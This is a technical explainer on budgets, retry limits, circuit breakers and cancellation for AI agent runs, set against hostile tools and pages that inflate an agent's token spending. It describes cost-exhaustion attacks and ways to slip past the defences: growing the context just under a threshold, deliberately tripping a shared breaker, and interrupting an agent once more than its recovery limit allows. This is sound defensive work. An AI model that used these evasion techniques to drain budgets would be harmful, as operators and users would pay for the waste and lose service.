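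A hostile tool can split one large result into many small ones, so the run also needs a cap on total tool output. The program can also track how fast the context grows. The medium setting in *Persistent Billable State* stopped a run when its input grew between two calls by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the first input. This rule stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. An attacker can avoid it by adding 9,999 tokens each time, if the first input is long enough. Zhang and colleagues built such a case, and their separate limit of 20,000 input tokens per call caught it at the third turn. But that limit suits only short tasks, because it would also stop the harmless ten-step example at step 9, when the input reaches 21,000 tokens.

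### A shared retry budget

Retrying a tool call helps when the failure is brief, but when it lasts, retries add load to a server that is already failing. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers about running large services, describes two limits on retries. A client, the program sending the requests, makes at most three attempts per request. It also retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests.

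Suppose a client has 1,000 requests and the server rejects nearly everything. Three attempts each would produce almost 3,000 requests. With the 10% limit, the number of retries R has to satisfy

$$R \le 0.1\,(1000+R),$$

so R is at most 111. The server then receives about 1,111 requests, or 1.1 times the original number instead of three. The limit rarely matters when only a few requests fail, because the client can still retry each of those.

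A single agent run makes too few calls to limit retries by percentage alone, since 10% of ten calls is one retry. The run can instead start with a small allowance that grows with successful calls, such as three retries plus one for every ten successes, so thirty successful calls would allow six retries. The 10% limit works better across all runs that use the same tool, where it prevents hundreds of agents from retrying at once during an outage.

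The budget has to cover retries by both the gateway and the model, because they use very different numbers of tokens. If the gateway repeats a call before it reports the failure, the retry uses no model tokens. If the model repeats the call three times, the ten-step example becomes a 13-step run and uses 221,000 input tokens instead of 140,000. The gateway should therefore retry short failures itself, waiting longer before each attempt and varying the wait randomly so that many runs don't retry at the same moment. If the retries fail, it should return an error saying that the tool is unavailable, so that the model can continue without it.

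The gateway shouldn't retry a call that was refused permission, because the next attempt will be refused too. The model can correct other errors, such as a badly formatted date. Counting every correction against the retry budget would cause false stops with unfamiliar tools, so the gateway can allow one or two corrections per call outside that budget. It should repeat a payment or an order only if the tool can recognise the second request as a duplicate.

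When every layer draws on a shared budget, retries also can't multiply across layers as they did in the earlier case, where one task caused 300 attempts. A cap of 20 calls and three retries for the whole task would limit that task to at most 23 attempts, as long as a restarted workflow keeps its old counts.

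## Setting a budget for the whole run and its parts

A run can stay within every cap described so far and still cost far more than its owner expected. To limit the total, the program gives each run a budget of tokens, money or time and subtracts from it as the run proceeds.

### How agents overspend in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents that spent more than their users intended. The cases come from public reports filed between 2023 and 2026 against 21 software projects for building or running agents. Khan treats them as accidents, not attacks. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got stuck in a loop while shortening its own history. In a third case, a single model call used as many as 2 million tokens, although the component making the call only observed the agent.

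The catalogue also has 47 related entries, such as requests for a spending limit that a framework didn't offer. Khan sorted all 110 by cause:

| Cause | Entries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | The agent repeats work that keeps failing |
| Poor cost tracking | 22 | The user can't see the cost, or the program reports it wrongly |
| Growing context | 13 | Each call sends more text than the last |
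| Growing storage | 13 | Stored data grows out of proportion to the task |
| No spending limit | 12 | The framework has no budget, or one that doesn't work reliably |
| Parallel sub-agents | 11 | Several sub-agents pass the same check before any of them records its cost |
| Ignored settings | 6 | The framework silently drops options meant for the model provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | An image takes up far more context than expected |

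The counts per cause are approximate. A second person sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately with the first about the causes, with a kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much more about the type of entry, such as a bug report or a feature request, with a kappa of 0.84.

The catalogue can't show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects that offered a cost limit or had a report of runaway costs. It also leaves out closed products and reports in other languages. In a separate check of 20 popular projects chosen without that filter, 12 had similar reports, although only one person classified them. Khan found no case in the catalogue where a fix came before any user had paid.

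### Why separate caps still need a total

The caps on replans, steps and sub-agents multiply. With eight replans and five steps per plan, the earlier example allowed 45 steps and about 2.2 million input tokens. If the agent may also start three sub-agents with the same caps, the four of them can use 8.8 million tokens without any agent exceeding a cap. That is 63 times as many as the harmless ten-step run used.

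A step limit is also a poor way to limit spending, because calls differ in price. Khan ran the same retry loop on several agent frameworks and model services with a spending target of $0.0054. The step and turn limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen let spending reach up to 1,395% of the target. These limits worked as designed, but some users in the catalogue had relied on them to control their bills.

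The caps are still useful alongside a budget, because they can stop a tight cycle before it uses up everything that is left.

A token budget makes runs easy to compare, but it counts input and output tokens equally even when output tokens cost more. At the June 2026 prices for Claude Haiku 4.5, 55,000 tokens cost $0.055 as input and $0.275 as output. An attacker who makes the model generate output instead of processing input can therefore cause five times the cost within the same token budget. An operator who mainly wants to limit the bill should set the budget in money and add a time limit.

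### Why the budget has to sit outside the agent

Telling the model how many tokens remain may help it plan, but it doesn't enforce the budget. Like the replan counts, the token balance should be stored outside the model's context, so that a gateway can refuse the next call regardless of the model's output.

A counter in the agent's own code can also fail, because several sub-agents may spend from the same budget at once. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that each made one call. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, the unit used in the table, and the safe versions reserved 31 beforehand.

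| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Spent | Sub-agents that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checked the balance, then recorded its cost after the call | 60 | 69 | 3 |
| Each reserved its worst-case cost before the call, one at a time | 60 | 23 | 1 |
| Each received a fixed third | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Each received a fixed third | 100 | 69 | 3 |

In the first row, all three sub-agents saw a full balance because none had recorded its cost yet. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works, not how often it occurs. The third row shows a disadvantage of fixed shares. Each sub-agent had 20 and needed 31, so none could start, even though the whole budget was enough for one.

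Khan's remedy is a small library in the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler can ensure that code uses a value at most once. Spending from a budget returns a new, smaller budget. Splitting a budget uses up the original and returns two parts. If a programmer tries to copy a budget, or to spend one that another agent has already received, the program doesn't compile.

The library prevents the mistake in the first row, but it doesn't limit spending better than a correct counter does. With a single agent, four lines of Python worked just as well. The library also protects a budget only within one Rust program, and none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. Agents that run in several programs or on several machines need a gateway in any case.

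When every sub-agent can reach the gateway, a shared balance wastes the least, as long as the gateway handles reservations one at a time. Sub-agents that may lose contact with it need fixed shares because, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, two agents that can't communicate cannot check whether the other has already spent a shared unit. They also warn against counting the same budget twice when two branches of a task merge. If both branches refer to the same leftover 10,000 tokens, the agent that combines their work has 10,000, not 20,000.

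Fixed shares also must not add up to more than the parent agent's budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) makes this a formal rule and reports no violations in its tests. It also reports that resource limits reduced token use by 90% and made it far less variable. This reduction depends on how many tokens the agent wasted without limits, so it can't be used to predict the reduction for another agent.

### Reserve before the call, settle after it

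Before each model call, the gateway adds the input tokens to the most output the call may produce, because it can't know the exact total in advance. If the sum exceeds what is left in the budget, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves that amount, sends the call, and returns the unused tokens to the budget when the provider reports the actual use.

Suppose a call has 12,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,000. The gateway reserves 16,000 tokens from the budget. If the model writes 900 tokens, the call uses 12,900 and the gateway returns the other 3,100.

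Checking the budget after each call is simpler but lets the last call exceed it. Khan compared six setups by running a retry loop on Claude Sonnet 4 with a $0.02 budget. The five that relied on step limits or on costs recorded after the call overspent in all 30 trials. The sixth, Khan's library, reserves money before each call and never overspent. In a further 160 trials with more varied model output, it neither overspent nor refused a call that the budget could cover.

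Reserving works only if the estimate is high enough, but a cautious estimate ties up money. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the text's length in bytes, reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. An adaptive method reserved about twice the actual cost in a typical case. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the reserved amount close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

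The unused part of each reservation is returned after the call, so over-reserving matters mostly near the end of a budget or when many calls run at once. In one test with a $0.05 budget, Khan's library refused 18 of 40 small tasks, although the agent had spent only $0.0404. A large output limit causes the same problem. If every call must reserve 16,000 output tokens, an agent with 15,000 left can't make another call, even to write a one-line answer.

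The estimate can also be too low for some reasoning models. Khan warns that providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. For such models, the operator needs a separate limit on reasoning and must include it in the reservation. An attacker could also write text that uses more tokens per byte than the estimate assumes, so an exact token count is safer for untrusted material.

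A call with an unknown result needs care because it may still succeed. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a budget allows two payments and agents A and B may make one each. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the program assumes the payment failed and returns A's allowance to the budget. B uses that allowance to make another payment, and then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget for two.

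Zhu and Wang therefore keep the reservation charged until the gateway has proof of what happened. If no proof arrives, the budget permanently loses that amount. The same rule suits a model call that times out, because the provider may still finish and charge for it. But an unreliable service can tie up much of the budget, and a hostile paid tool could do so deliberately by never confirming a call. A limit on unresolved calls per tool would contain this.

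### How large the budget should be

An operator can base the budget on successful runs of the same kind of task, with the same model and tools. Runs that an earlier limit cut short don't belong in this sample, because the task needed more than they had used. Counting them as complete would make the budget too small.

A run needs a larger budget than the amount it finally spends, because the gateway has to reserve the worst case for each call. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, take this into account. If call j reserves q_j and settles at c_j, a run of m calls needs a starting budget of

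$$Y=\max_{1\le j\le m}\bigl(c_1+\dots+c_{j-1}+q_j\bigr).$$

For example, three calls might reserve 16,000, 18,000 and 20,000 tokens but use only 12,900, 14,500 and 16,200. The run uses 43,600 tokens in total, but it needs a budget of 47,400 because the first two calls have already used 27,400 when the third reserves 20,000.

The operator calculates Y for each successful run and then sets the budget in four steps:

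1. Choose a high percentile, such as the 95th. Suppose that 95% of the runs needed at most 235,000 tokens.
2. Add a margin for small differences in counting. With a margin of 2%, the result is about 240,000.
3. Add a reserve for recovery. If the reserve is to be 20% of the total, the total is 240,000 divided by 0.8, or 300,000.
4. Divide the 240,000 among the subtasks, based on what each one needed in the sample.

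A budget at the 95th percentile stops roughly one legitimate run in 20 unless the reserve covers the excess. Dividing the budget among subtasks makes this worse. If each of four subtasks is limited to its own 95th percentile, the chance that all four stay within their limits is only about 81%, assuming their needs are independent. Each subtask would need a limit at nearly the 99th percentile to keep the overall figure at 95%.

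Chen, Lyu and colleagues avoid this by basing the allowance on the most demanding subtask of each sample task. All subtasks of the same kind get the same allowance, which rises only if the first call alone needs more. But an easy subtask then gets as much as a hard one, so an attacker who reaches the easy one can waste most of its allowance.

The sample also has to be large enough. Their method corrects the first estimate with tasks left out of the calculation. It ranks these n tasks by how far they exceeded the estimate and uses the one at rank

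$$\lceil 0.95\,(n+1)\rceil .$$

With 100 tasks, the rank is 96. With fewer than 19 tasks, the rank is higher than the number of tasks, so the method can't set a budget. One of the five task groups in the tests had only three training tasks, so its budgets must have been set another way.

The method also treats a failed training task as needing an infinite budget, so it can't set a usable budget if more than about one in 20 training tasks fail. The agents failed far more often than that in most groups of test tasks, so the researchers probably repeated training runs or chose which ones to use. Choosing them could make the budgets too small for difficult tasks.

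A budget based on short tasks can also be too low for longer ones. In *Persistent Billable State*, a study of tool results that keep adding to an agent's bill, the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. A limit of $0.10, four times that amount, still interrupted 9 of 24 longer legitimate workflows.

### Budgets per subtask, run, user and day

Budgets at different levels stop different kinds of waste:

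| Budget | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Per subtask | Waste in one part of a task | An agent that keeps creating new subtasks |
| Per run | The cost of one task | Many runs, or one task restarted as a new run |
| Per user | Repeated requests from one account | Many accounts, or a hostile page that many users' agents read |
| Per day | The bill for the whole service | One attacker who uses up everyone's allowance |

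A run that uses its full 300,000 tokens costs $0.30 at Haiku's uncached input price. If 10,000 runs read the same hostile page, they can cost $3,000 without any of them exceeding its budget. Only the daily budget stops this, but once it is spent, the service is down for everyone. An alert at half the daily budget gives the operator time to find and block the page.

LiteLLM, a gateway for calls to many model providers, can limit both the number of model calls in a session and the money spent. Its documentation page, *Agent Iteration Budgets*, uses 25 calls and $5 as an example. When a session exceeds either limit, the gateway refuses further calls with an error.

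The gateway adds the cost of each successful call to the session's total and compares that total with the limit before the next call. The sample error message in the documentation shows a session that ended at $5.0032. One call can't exceed the limit by much, but parallel calls can. If a session has spent $4.99 and starts 20 calls at $0.30 each, all of them may pass the check and bring the total to $10.99. To allow for this, an operator can lower the limit by the worst-case cost of all the calls that may run at once.

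Long or restarted runs can exceed a session budget. The counters expire after one hour by default, so a longer run may receive a new budget unless the operator extends this period. LiteLLM recognises a session by an identifier that the caller sends. The operator can require an identifier, but a program that sends a new one with each restart still gets a new budget. The host should therefore assign the identifier itself, and a per-user or daily budget should still apply across sessions.

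When several budgets apply, the strictest should take precedence. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider limit the whole account, the company divide that amount among its applications, and users be able to set lower limits for their own tasks. Each level can lower the allowance it receives but not raise it.

A budget can also grow as the agent makes progress. One tested version starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 after the host verifies certain milestones. Reports of progress from the model or a tool don't raise it. With Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 of 24 workflows under this budget, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

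The test didn't include a fixed limit of $0.16, under which the agent might have completed just as many tasks. The likely advantage of milestones is that an attack that prevents all progress can waste only the first $0.10. But an attacker who lets the agent reach the milestones can still use up the larger amount.

### A fixed task graph with one grant per subtask

*Bounded Autonomy* combines a total budget, subtask budgets and a reserve. The host controls the task, and every model and tool call passes through its gateway. The design assumes that an attacker can control tool results, documents and error messages, but not the host.

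Before the run starts, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks. In a refund task, for example, the agent might have to find the order, check whether the customer is entitled to a refund, and then issue it. The graph records which subtasks depend on others and which tools each one may use. The agent can replan within a subtask as often as its budget allows, but it can't add, rename or reorder subtasks.

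The host makes a subtask available only after confirming that the earlier ones are complete. It checks this in the company's own records, such as the order database, and ignores claims by the agent or a tool. The agent never sees the exact test. After each subtask, the host replaces the conversation with a short list of confirmed facts and remaining duties, so later subtasks don't use tokens on the old history. It builds this list with fixed rules, without an extra model call.

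Each subtask receives one grant of tokens when it starts. Retrying, restarting, replanning or changing the agent's identity doesn't renew it. This prevents an agent from getting more tokens by adding steps to its plan, as it could under a per-step cap. The host also refuses to start a subtask if the full grant isn't available, because a smaller one would probably run out before the work is done.

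The gateway reserves the most that each call could use, records the actual use afterwards, and then checks the result before passing it to the agent. It also checks for identical calls, repeated errors and long stretches without changes to the company's records. The host freezes the subtask if the gateway finds any of these or the grant runs out.

A frozen subtask can continue only with tokens from the recovery pool, a fixed reserve for the whole run. In the tests, the pool held 10% of the total, and the host allowed at most three recovery attempts per run. The pool is not refilled, because an attacker could then interrupt the agent repeatedly to give it more tokens to waste.

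Before attempting recovery, the host checks which actions have already taken effect. It keeps the completed ones and retries an action only if it can confirm that the action never happened, so it doesn't repeat a payment whose outcome is unknown. It then builds a new context from confirmed facts and leaves out the suspicious material.

### A worked ledger

Suppose a run has a budget of 300,000 tokens, with 20% held for recovery. The host grants the first subtask 55,000 tokens, based on an estimated need of about 53,900 plus a 2% margin. The gateway then reserves 16,000 tokens for the call from the earlier example and settles it at 12,900.

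Next, a tool returns a 512 KiB result, which is about 131,000 tokens at four bytes per token. The subtask has 42,100 tokens left, so the gateway refuses to send the next model call, and the host freezes the subtask. A recovery attempt without the oversized result uses 20,000 tokens and completes the work.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask | Unassigned | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
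| Run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Subtask receives its grant | 0 | 0 | 55,000 | 185,000 | 60,000 |
| Gateway reserves the call | 0 | 16,000 | 39,000 | 185,000 | 60,000 |
| Call settles | 12,900 | 0 | 42,100 | 185,000 | 60,000 |
| Gateway refuses the next call | 12,900 | 0 | 42,100 | 185,000 | 60,000 |
| Recovery attempt ends | 32,900 | 0 | 42,100 | 185,000 | 40,000 |
| Host confirms completion | 32,900 | 0 | 0 | 227,100 | 40,000 |

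Every row adds up to 300,000 tokens. If the host checks this after each change, it can detect lost or duplicated tokens immediately. The subtask's unused 42,100 tokens return to the unassigned balance only at the end, and the recovery pool stays at 40,000 for the rest of the run.

### Tests against three attacks

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the design on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated customer. They used 354 tasks to estimate the budgets, 88 to choose settings and 127 for the final test. The comparison agent had the same task graph and tools, but no budgets, host checks or recovery.

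The defence did little harm when nobody attacked. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Success rates in individual task groups rose by as much as ten percentage points and fell by as much as five, but some groups had only 20 test tasks, so one task changes the result by five points.

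The following results are for Qwen at the strongest setting of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Change | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Up to four extra messages of 128 KiB that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 43%, against 57% without |
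| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 48%, against 43% without |

The defence kept token use within 20% of normal in all three cases. Without it, the large result raised token use to about five times the normal level, roughly as expected if the model processed 131,000 extra tokens five or six times. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, with savings of about 74%, 14% and 8%.

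The 76.9% saving on large results is the most impressive, but the test didn't compare the defence with simply shortening each result, so it's unclear how much the more complicated design adds beyond a size limit. The attack added repetitive text to the end of a genuine answer. Keeping only the first 2,000 tokens would have removed nearly all of it, without a task graph or a recovery attempt. An attacker could put the padding first, but a tool that returns the useful fields separately would handle that too.

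The attack with persistent messages sent up to four messages of 128 KiB but added only about 95,000 tokens to the average undefended run, less than a single 64 KiB tool result added in the other test. Many runs may have failed or ended before they received all four messages.

The defence also sharply reduced success at this setting, although it had done about as well as the comparison agent with one, two or three messages. This may be because the agent is limited to three recovery attempts, so it cannot recover from a fourth interruption. An attacker who knows the limit only has to interrupt the agent one more time than it allows.

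The 5.1% saving on errors probably understates how much a budget can save, because each task received at most four false errors before the tools worked normally again. A hostile tool can return errors indefinitely, and an undefended agent might then continue until it reached its limit of 100 steps. The test doesn't cover this case, where a budget would matter most.

The design also depends on a program being able to check that a task is complete, as it can by looking for a refund in the records. A research report or a new software design has no such record, and nobody can list all its subtasks beforehand. An operator can still use a total budget, reservations and a reserve for open-ended work, but has less basis for deciding when to release more tokens because there are no confirmed subtasks.

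### When a budget turns a large bill into a failed task

The tests of Bounded Autonomy without its recovery pool show how often an attack on an agent with a budget ends in a failed task. Success is averaged over all strengths of each attack on Qwen.

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Interrupted subtasks that recovered | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent messages | 21% | 58% | 77% | 39% |
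| Large results | 23% | 64% | 81% | 19% |
| False errors | 31% | 55% | 59% | 32% |

The same agent completed 76% of tasks without attacks, so with budgets but no recovery, the attacks made more than half of the otherwise successful tasks fail. The recovery pool reversed much of this loss, and the agent used less than 40% of the pool's tokens. The size of the pool seems to have mattered less than the number of attempts and the agent's ability to finish the work.

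Tokens per task can make a defence look better than it is, because a failed task may use few tokens but is still worthless. Dividing average tokens per task by the success rate gives the tokens per completed task. With four persistent messages, this figure is about 482,000 without the defence and 495,000 with it, so the 22.5% saving in tokens per task disappears. With four false errors, the defence reduces the figure from about 508,000 to 432,000.

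The right budget depends on what a failed task costs. Suppose that raising the budget from 300,000 to 600,000 tokens lets another 2% of legitimate runs finish, and that completing a failed task by hand takes $5 worth of a person's time. The larger budget then saves an average of $0.10 of that time per run. At $1 per million tokens, the extra 300,000 tokens cost at most $0.30 per run. If the additional 2% and another 1% that are attacked all use the full extra amount, the average extra cost is $0.009 per run.

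In this example, a tight budget costs more in failed tasks than it saves on model use. The result changes if the model is far more expensive, if failed tasks cost little, or if an attacker can reach most of the runs. In the last case, a daily budget limits total spending, so the operator can still give each run a generous budget.

Some tasks need a larger budget even when nothing has gone wrong. As with extra replans, the user should have to approve any increase explicitly. The request should include a specific amount and a list of the subtasks the host has confirmed, so the user can tell a long task from an attack.

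## Stopping a run: circuit breakers and cancellation

A budget of 300,000 tokens stops a run only when nearly all the tokens are used, even if the agent has been stuck since step 5. A circuit breaker can stop it earlier by refusing further calls after signs of trouble, such as repeated errors. Work already in progress may continue, so the program also has to cancel it.

### How a circuit breaker works

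The name comes from the electrical switch that cuts off a circuit when too much current flows. Michael Nygard popularised the software version in *Release It!*, a book about keeping large systems running. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, explains the problem it solves. When a remote service hangs, the programs that call it have to wait, and they can run out of resources and fail too. A circuit breaker sits between the caller and the service and has three states:

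| State | What happens to a call | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The breaker passes it on and counts failures | It opens when failures reach a threshold |
| Open | The breaker returns an error without making the call | It becomes half-open after a waiting period |
| Half-open | The breaker lets a trial call through | It closes if the trial succeeds, and opens again if it fails |

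In Fowler's simplest example, the breaker opens after five timeouts in a row and any success resets the count, so a tool that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once would never open it. Fowler also suggests using a failure rate, such as 50%, and different thresholds for different errors, such as 10 timeouts but only 3 failed connections. The version in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a set period and closes again only after several successful trials in a row. This version suits agents better because a hostile tool could answer one trial correctly and then go back to failing.

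A circuit breaker mainly saves time. If a tool hangs until a 60-second timeout, 20 calls in sequence take 20 minutes. A breaker that opens after three failures reduces this to about three minutes plus any trial calls. Each refused call still uses a step, so the refusal message should include how long the tool will be unavailable. The tool should stay in the model's list, because removing it would invalidate the prompt cache.

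A breaker can't replace a budget, because an agent that wastes tokens without repeating calls or causing errors may never trip it.

The half-open state works well for a tool, which may recover by itself. A run stuck in a loop probably won't, because the model will see the same context after the wait. A breaker for a whole run should therefore stay open until something relevant changes, such as the user logging in or the program removing a misleading page from the context.

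### Signals that a run is in trouble

Four signals are useful for agents. The rules in this table are examples, and an operator should test them on its own successful runs.

| Signal | Example rule | What it misses | Legitimate work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Third identical call with the same result | Calls with slightly different arguments | Checking on a slow job |
| Errors | Three errors in the last five steps | Useless calls that succeed | Fixing a program whose tests keep failing |
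| No change in the task's state | Five steps without confirmed progress | Worthless work that looks like progress | Long reading before the first result |
| Fast spending | One result of more than 10,000 tokens | Slow, steady waste | Reading a long contract |

The state fingerprints described earlier can detect repeated calls, but polling (checking repeatedly whether a job has finished) looks just like a loop. *Tasks*, a Model Context Protocol extension for slow jobs, helps to tell the two apart. A server that supports it can answer a tool call with a task number, a status and a suggested interval between checks. The gateway can exempt status checks from the repetition rule if they keep to this interval. The gateway also needs its own deadline, because the server can change the interval and may report indefinitely that the job is still running.

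Whether a breaker detects a failure depends on what it counts as an error. Under the same extension, a tool call that returns an error message can still have the status "completed", with the error marked inside the result. A breaker that checks only the status would count that call as a success. A hostile tool can also return an apology or an empty list without marking any error.

Lack of progress is the most informative signal but also the hardest to measure. As with the confirmed subtasks described earlier, the program has to check progress independently, for example by counting files saved, tests passed or form fields completed. For research tasks, counting new documents is easy but unreliable, because an attacker can generate any number of them.

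A gateway can track a run's spending per minute and per step, and compare both with earlier runs of the same kind. A slow tool keeps spending per minute low even if every result is huge, while a burst of parallel calls can greatly increase spending within one step.

### The signals in a ten-step run

Suppose a user asks an agent to download invoices A, B and C from a supplier's website. The first input has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, except for a help page that adds 20,000. The last column applies the example rules above.

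| Step | Action | Result | Total input tokens | Signal that trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the list of invoices | Three invoices | 5,000 | |
| 2 | Download A | Saved | 12,000 | |
| 3 | Download B | Timeout | 21,000 | |
| 4 | Open the help page | A very long page | 32,000 | Fast spending |
| 5 | Download B in another format | Timeout | 63,000 | |
| 6 | Download B | Timeout | 96,000 | Errors |
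| 7 | Open the status page | "Try again shortly" | 131,000 | No change in state |
| 8 | Search the user's mail for B | Nothing found | 168,000 | |
| 9 | Download B | Timeout | 207,000 | Identical calls |
| 10 | Open the status page | "Try again shortly" | 248,000 | |

Without a breaker, a budget of 300,000 input tokens would not stop this run until step 12. With a threshold of three, Fowler's simplest rule would never trip the breaker, because the agent never gets more than two errors in a row.

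Stopping the run at step 4 would be a false stop, since a long help page is no reason to abandon the task. Cutting the page to 2,000 tokens would be better and save 108,000 tokens by step 10. Step 6 is a good time for the program to intervene by blocking further attempts to download B and telling the agent to continue with C. Blocking the download tool altogether would also prevent the agent from getting C, which may be available.

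The same trace could come from a harmless website that needs a few minutes to prepare invoice B. The signals at steps 6, 7 and 9 would then all be false alarms. The program can't distinguish the two cases unless the site provides a job number or an expected completion time, so the first response to a signal should do little damage if the signal is wrong.

### Microsoft's TokenOps

TokenOps, an open-source system built by Microsoft, tries changing a run before stopping it. Before each call, a thin layer of code around the model and tools checks how much the run has spent. It can let the call through, shorten it, send it to a cheaper model or refuse it. Microsoft calls these changes steering. If steering doesn't help, the system halts the run, and a breaker refuses every later call until an operator resumes the run.

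The circuit breaker follows ten fixed policies. One detects a repeated action and result, adds a correction to the model's context, and halts the run if the repetition continues. Another switches to a cheaper model or trims the prompt, once per run, when spending reaches about 80% of the budget. No language model takes part in these decisions, so text on a hostile page can't prevent the breaker from stopping the run by manipulating a model. The page can still influence how the agent responds to a correction.

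Microsoft built a test in which one agent searches the web and passes its findings to another agent, which summarises them. The search results have text cut off and prices hidden, so the first agent keeps searching. TokenOps switches that agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it has, then limits the length of the next answer, and halts the run when the money runs out.

In 27 trials on tasks for two existing agent systems, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, or by 78.9%, and the number of runs that finished within the spending cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no controls, so the trials don't show how much steering adds to a simple budget or repeat limit. A run that finishes within the cap may also give a wrong or useless answer, for example when the agent has to summarize incomplete search results.

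Microsoft hasn't yet reported how often TokenOps halts a run that would have succeeded, which an operator would need to know before setting strict thresholds. The default setting reads a local copy of the run's spending and updates the shared record after each call. This is fast, but parallel agents can overspend before their copies are synchronized. A stricter setting reads the shared record before every call, which adds a short delay.

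### What one breaker should cover

A breaker can cover one tool, one run, one user or the whole service. Narrow breakers are slow to react to a shared failure. If 1,000 runs each try a dead server three times before their own breakers open, the server receives 3,000 calls. A breaker shared by all runs could open after the first few dozen calls.

A circuit breaker shared between customers lets one customer block the others from using a tool. Suppose the breaker opens when half of the calls in the last minute have failed. If the other customers make 100 successful calls in that minute, an attacker can open the breaker with 100 calls that are certain to fail, such as requests for records that don't exist. By repeating this each time the breaker closes, the attacker can keep a working tool unavailable to everyone.

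Shared quotas allow a similar attack. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose applications share a quota of requests to a scanning service. An attacker who controls one application can use up the quota, so an agent in another application can no longer scan its files.

A shared breaker should therefore ignore errors that a caller can cause deliberately, such as missing records and refused permissions. It can also require failures from several unrelated users before it opens, and limit how much any one user contributes to the count. When the breaker is half-open, the gateway can send its own harmless test request instead of relying on the next customer's call. These rules make the attack harder, but an attacker can still succeed with many accounts or with a request that crashes the tool.

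A breaker for one user contains an abusive account. It is a poor response to a hostile web page, because the users whose agents read the page did nothing wrong. The operator should block the page instead. A breaker for the whole service is the last resort, because an attacker who trips it causes the outage the limits are meant to prevent. It can do less damage by pausing only new runs or only the most expensive tools.

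### Passing a deadline down

When a breaker stops a run, a model call and several tools or sub-agents may still be running. A shared deadline limits how long they can continue, just as it shortens the timeout of a single tool call.

Suppose a run has a ten-minute limit and starts a sub-agent after seven minutes. If the sub-agent has its own five-minute timeout, it could continue until minute 12. A shared deadline gives it three minutes, or two and a half if the program reserves 30 seconds for the final answer. The sub-agent then passes its remaining time on to its own tools. Sending the remaining time avoids errors when machines' clocks disagree, although each machine should subtract the time the message took to arrive if it can.

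The gateway should first mark the whole run as stopped, so that it refuses all new calls. It can then cancel the sub-agents, their tools and the model calls in progress. If the program cancels a tool call first, a sub-agent may treat the cancellation as an ordinary failure and call another tool.

### What MCP and A2A promise

MCP connects agents to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent hand a task to another agent, often one that a different company runs. Both protocols have a way to request cancellation, but neither guarantees that the work will stop. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates a major release of A2A to March 2026.

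| What the client cancels | How it cancels | What the server has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary MCP request over a web connection | It closes the response stream | Treat this as a cancellation |
| An ordinary MCP request to a local program | It sends a message with the request's number | It should stop, but may ignore the message if it can't cancel the request |
| A slow job under the MCP Tasks extension | It sends a separate cancellation request | Acknowledge the request, but not stop the job |
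| An A2A task | It sends a cancellation request with the task's number | Try to cancel, without guaranteeing success |

Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, only the client can cancel an ordinary request, although a server still sends a cancellation message when it closes a stream of updates (Model Context Protocol, *Cancellation*, 2026). The previous revision let either side cancel a request (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

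A server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation, so a client that crashes doesn't have to send anything to stop the work. But a brief network failure can also cancel a legitimate request. The client may extend its timeout whenever the server reports progress. A hostile server could keep reporting progress, so the specification recommends a maximum timeout that applies regardless.

Servers should stop a cancelled request and free its resources, but the Model Context Protocol's official Ruby toolkit doesn't forcibly end a tool, according to its guide, *Cancellation*. A long-running tool's own code has to check regularly whether the client has cancelled. If it never checks, the tool will continue until it finishes or the operating system stops it.

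The July 2026 revision moved slow jobs into the separate Tasks extension, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Once the server has replied with a task number, the original request is complete, so closing the connection no longer cancels the job. The client has to send the extension's own cancellation request instead. The server still controls whether and when the job stops, and the job may finish normally. The client is allowed to delete its record of the job as soon as it has requested cancellation, but an operator should keep the record until the outcome is clear.

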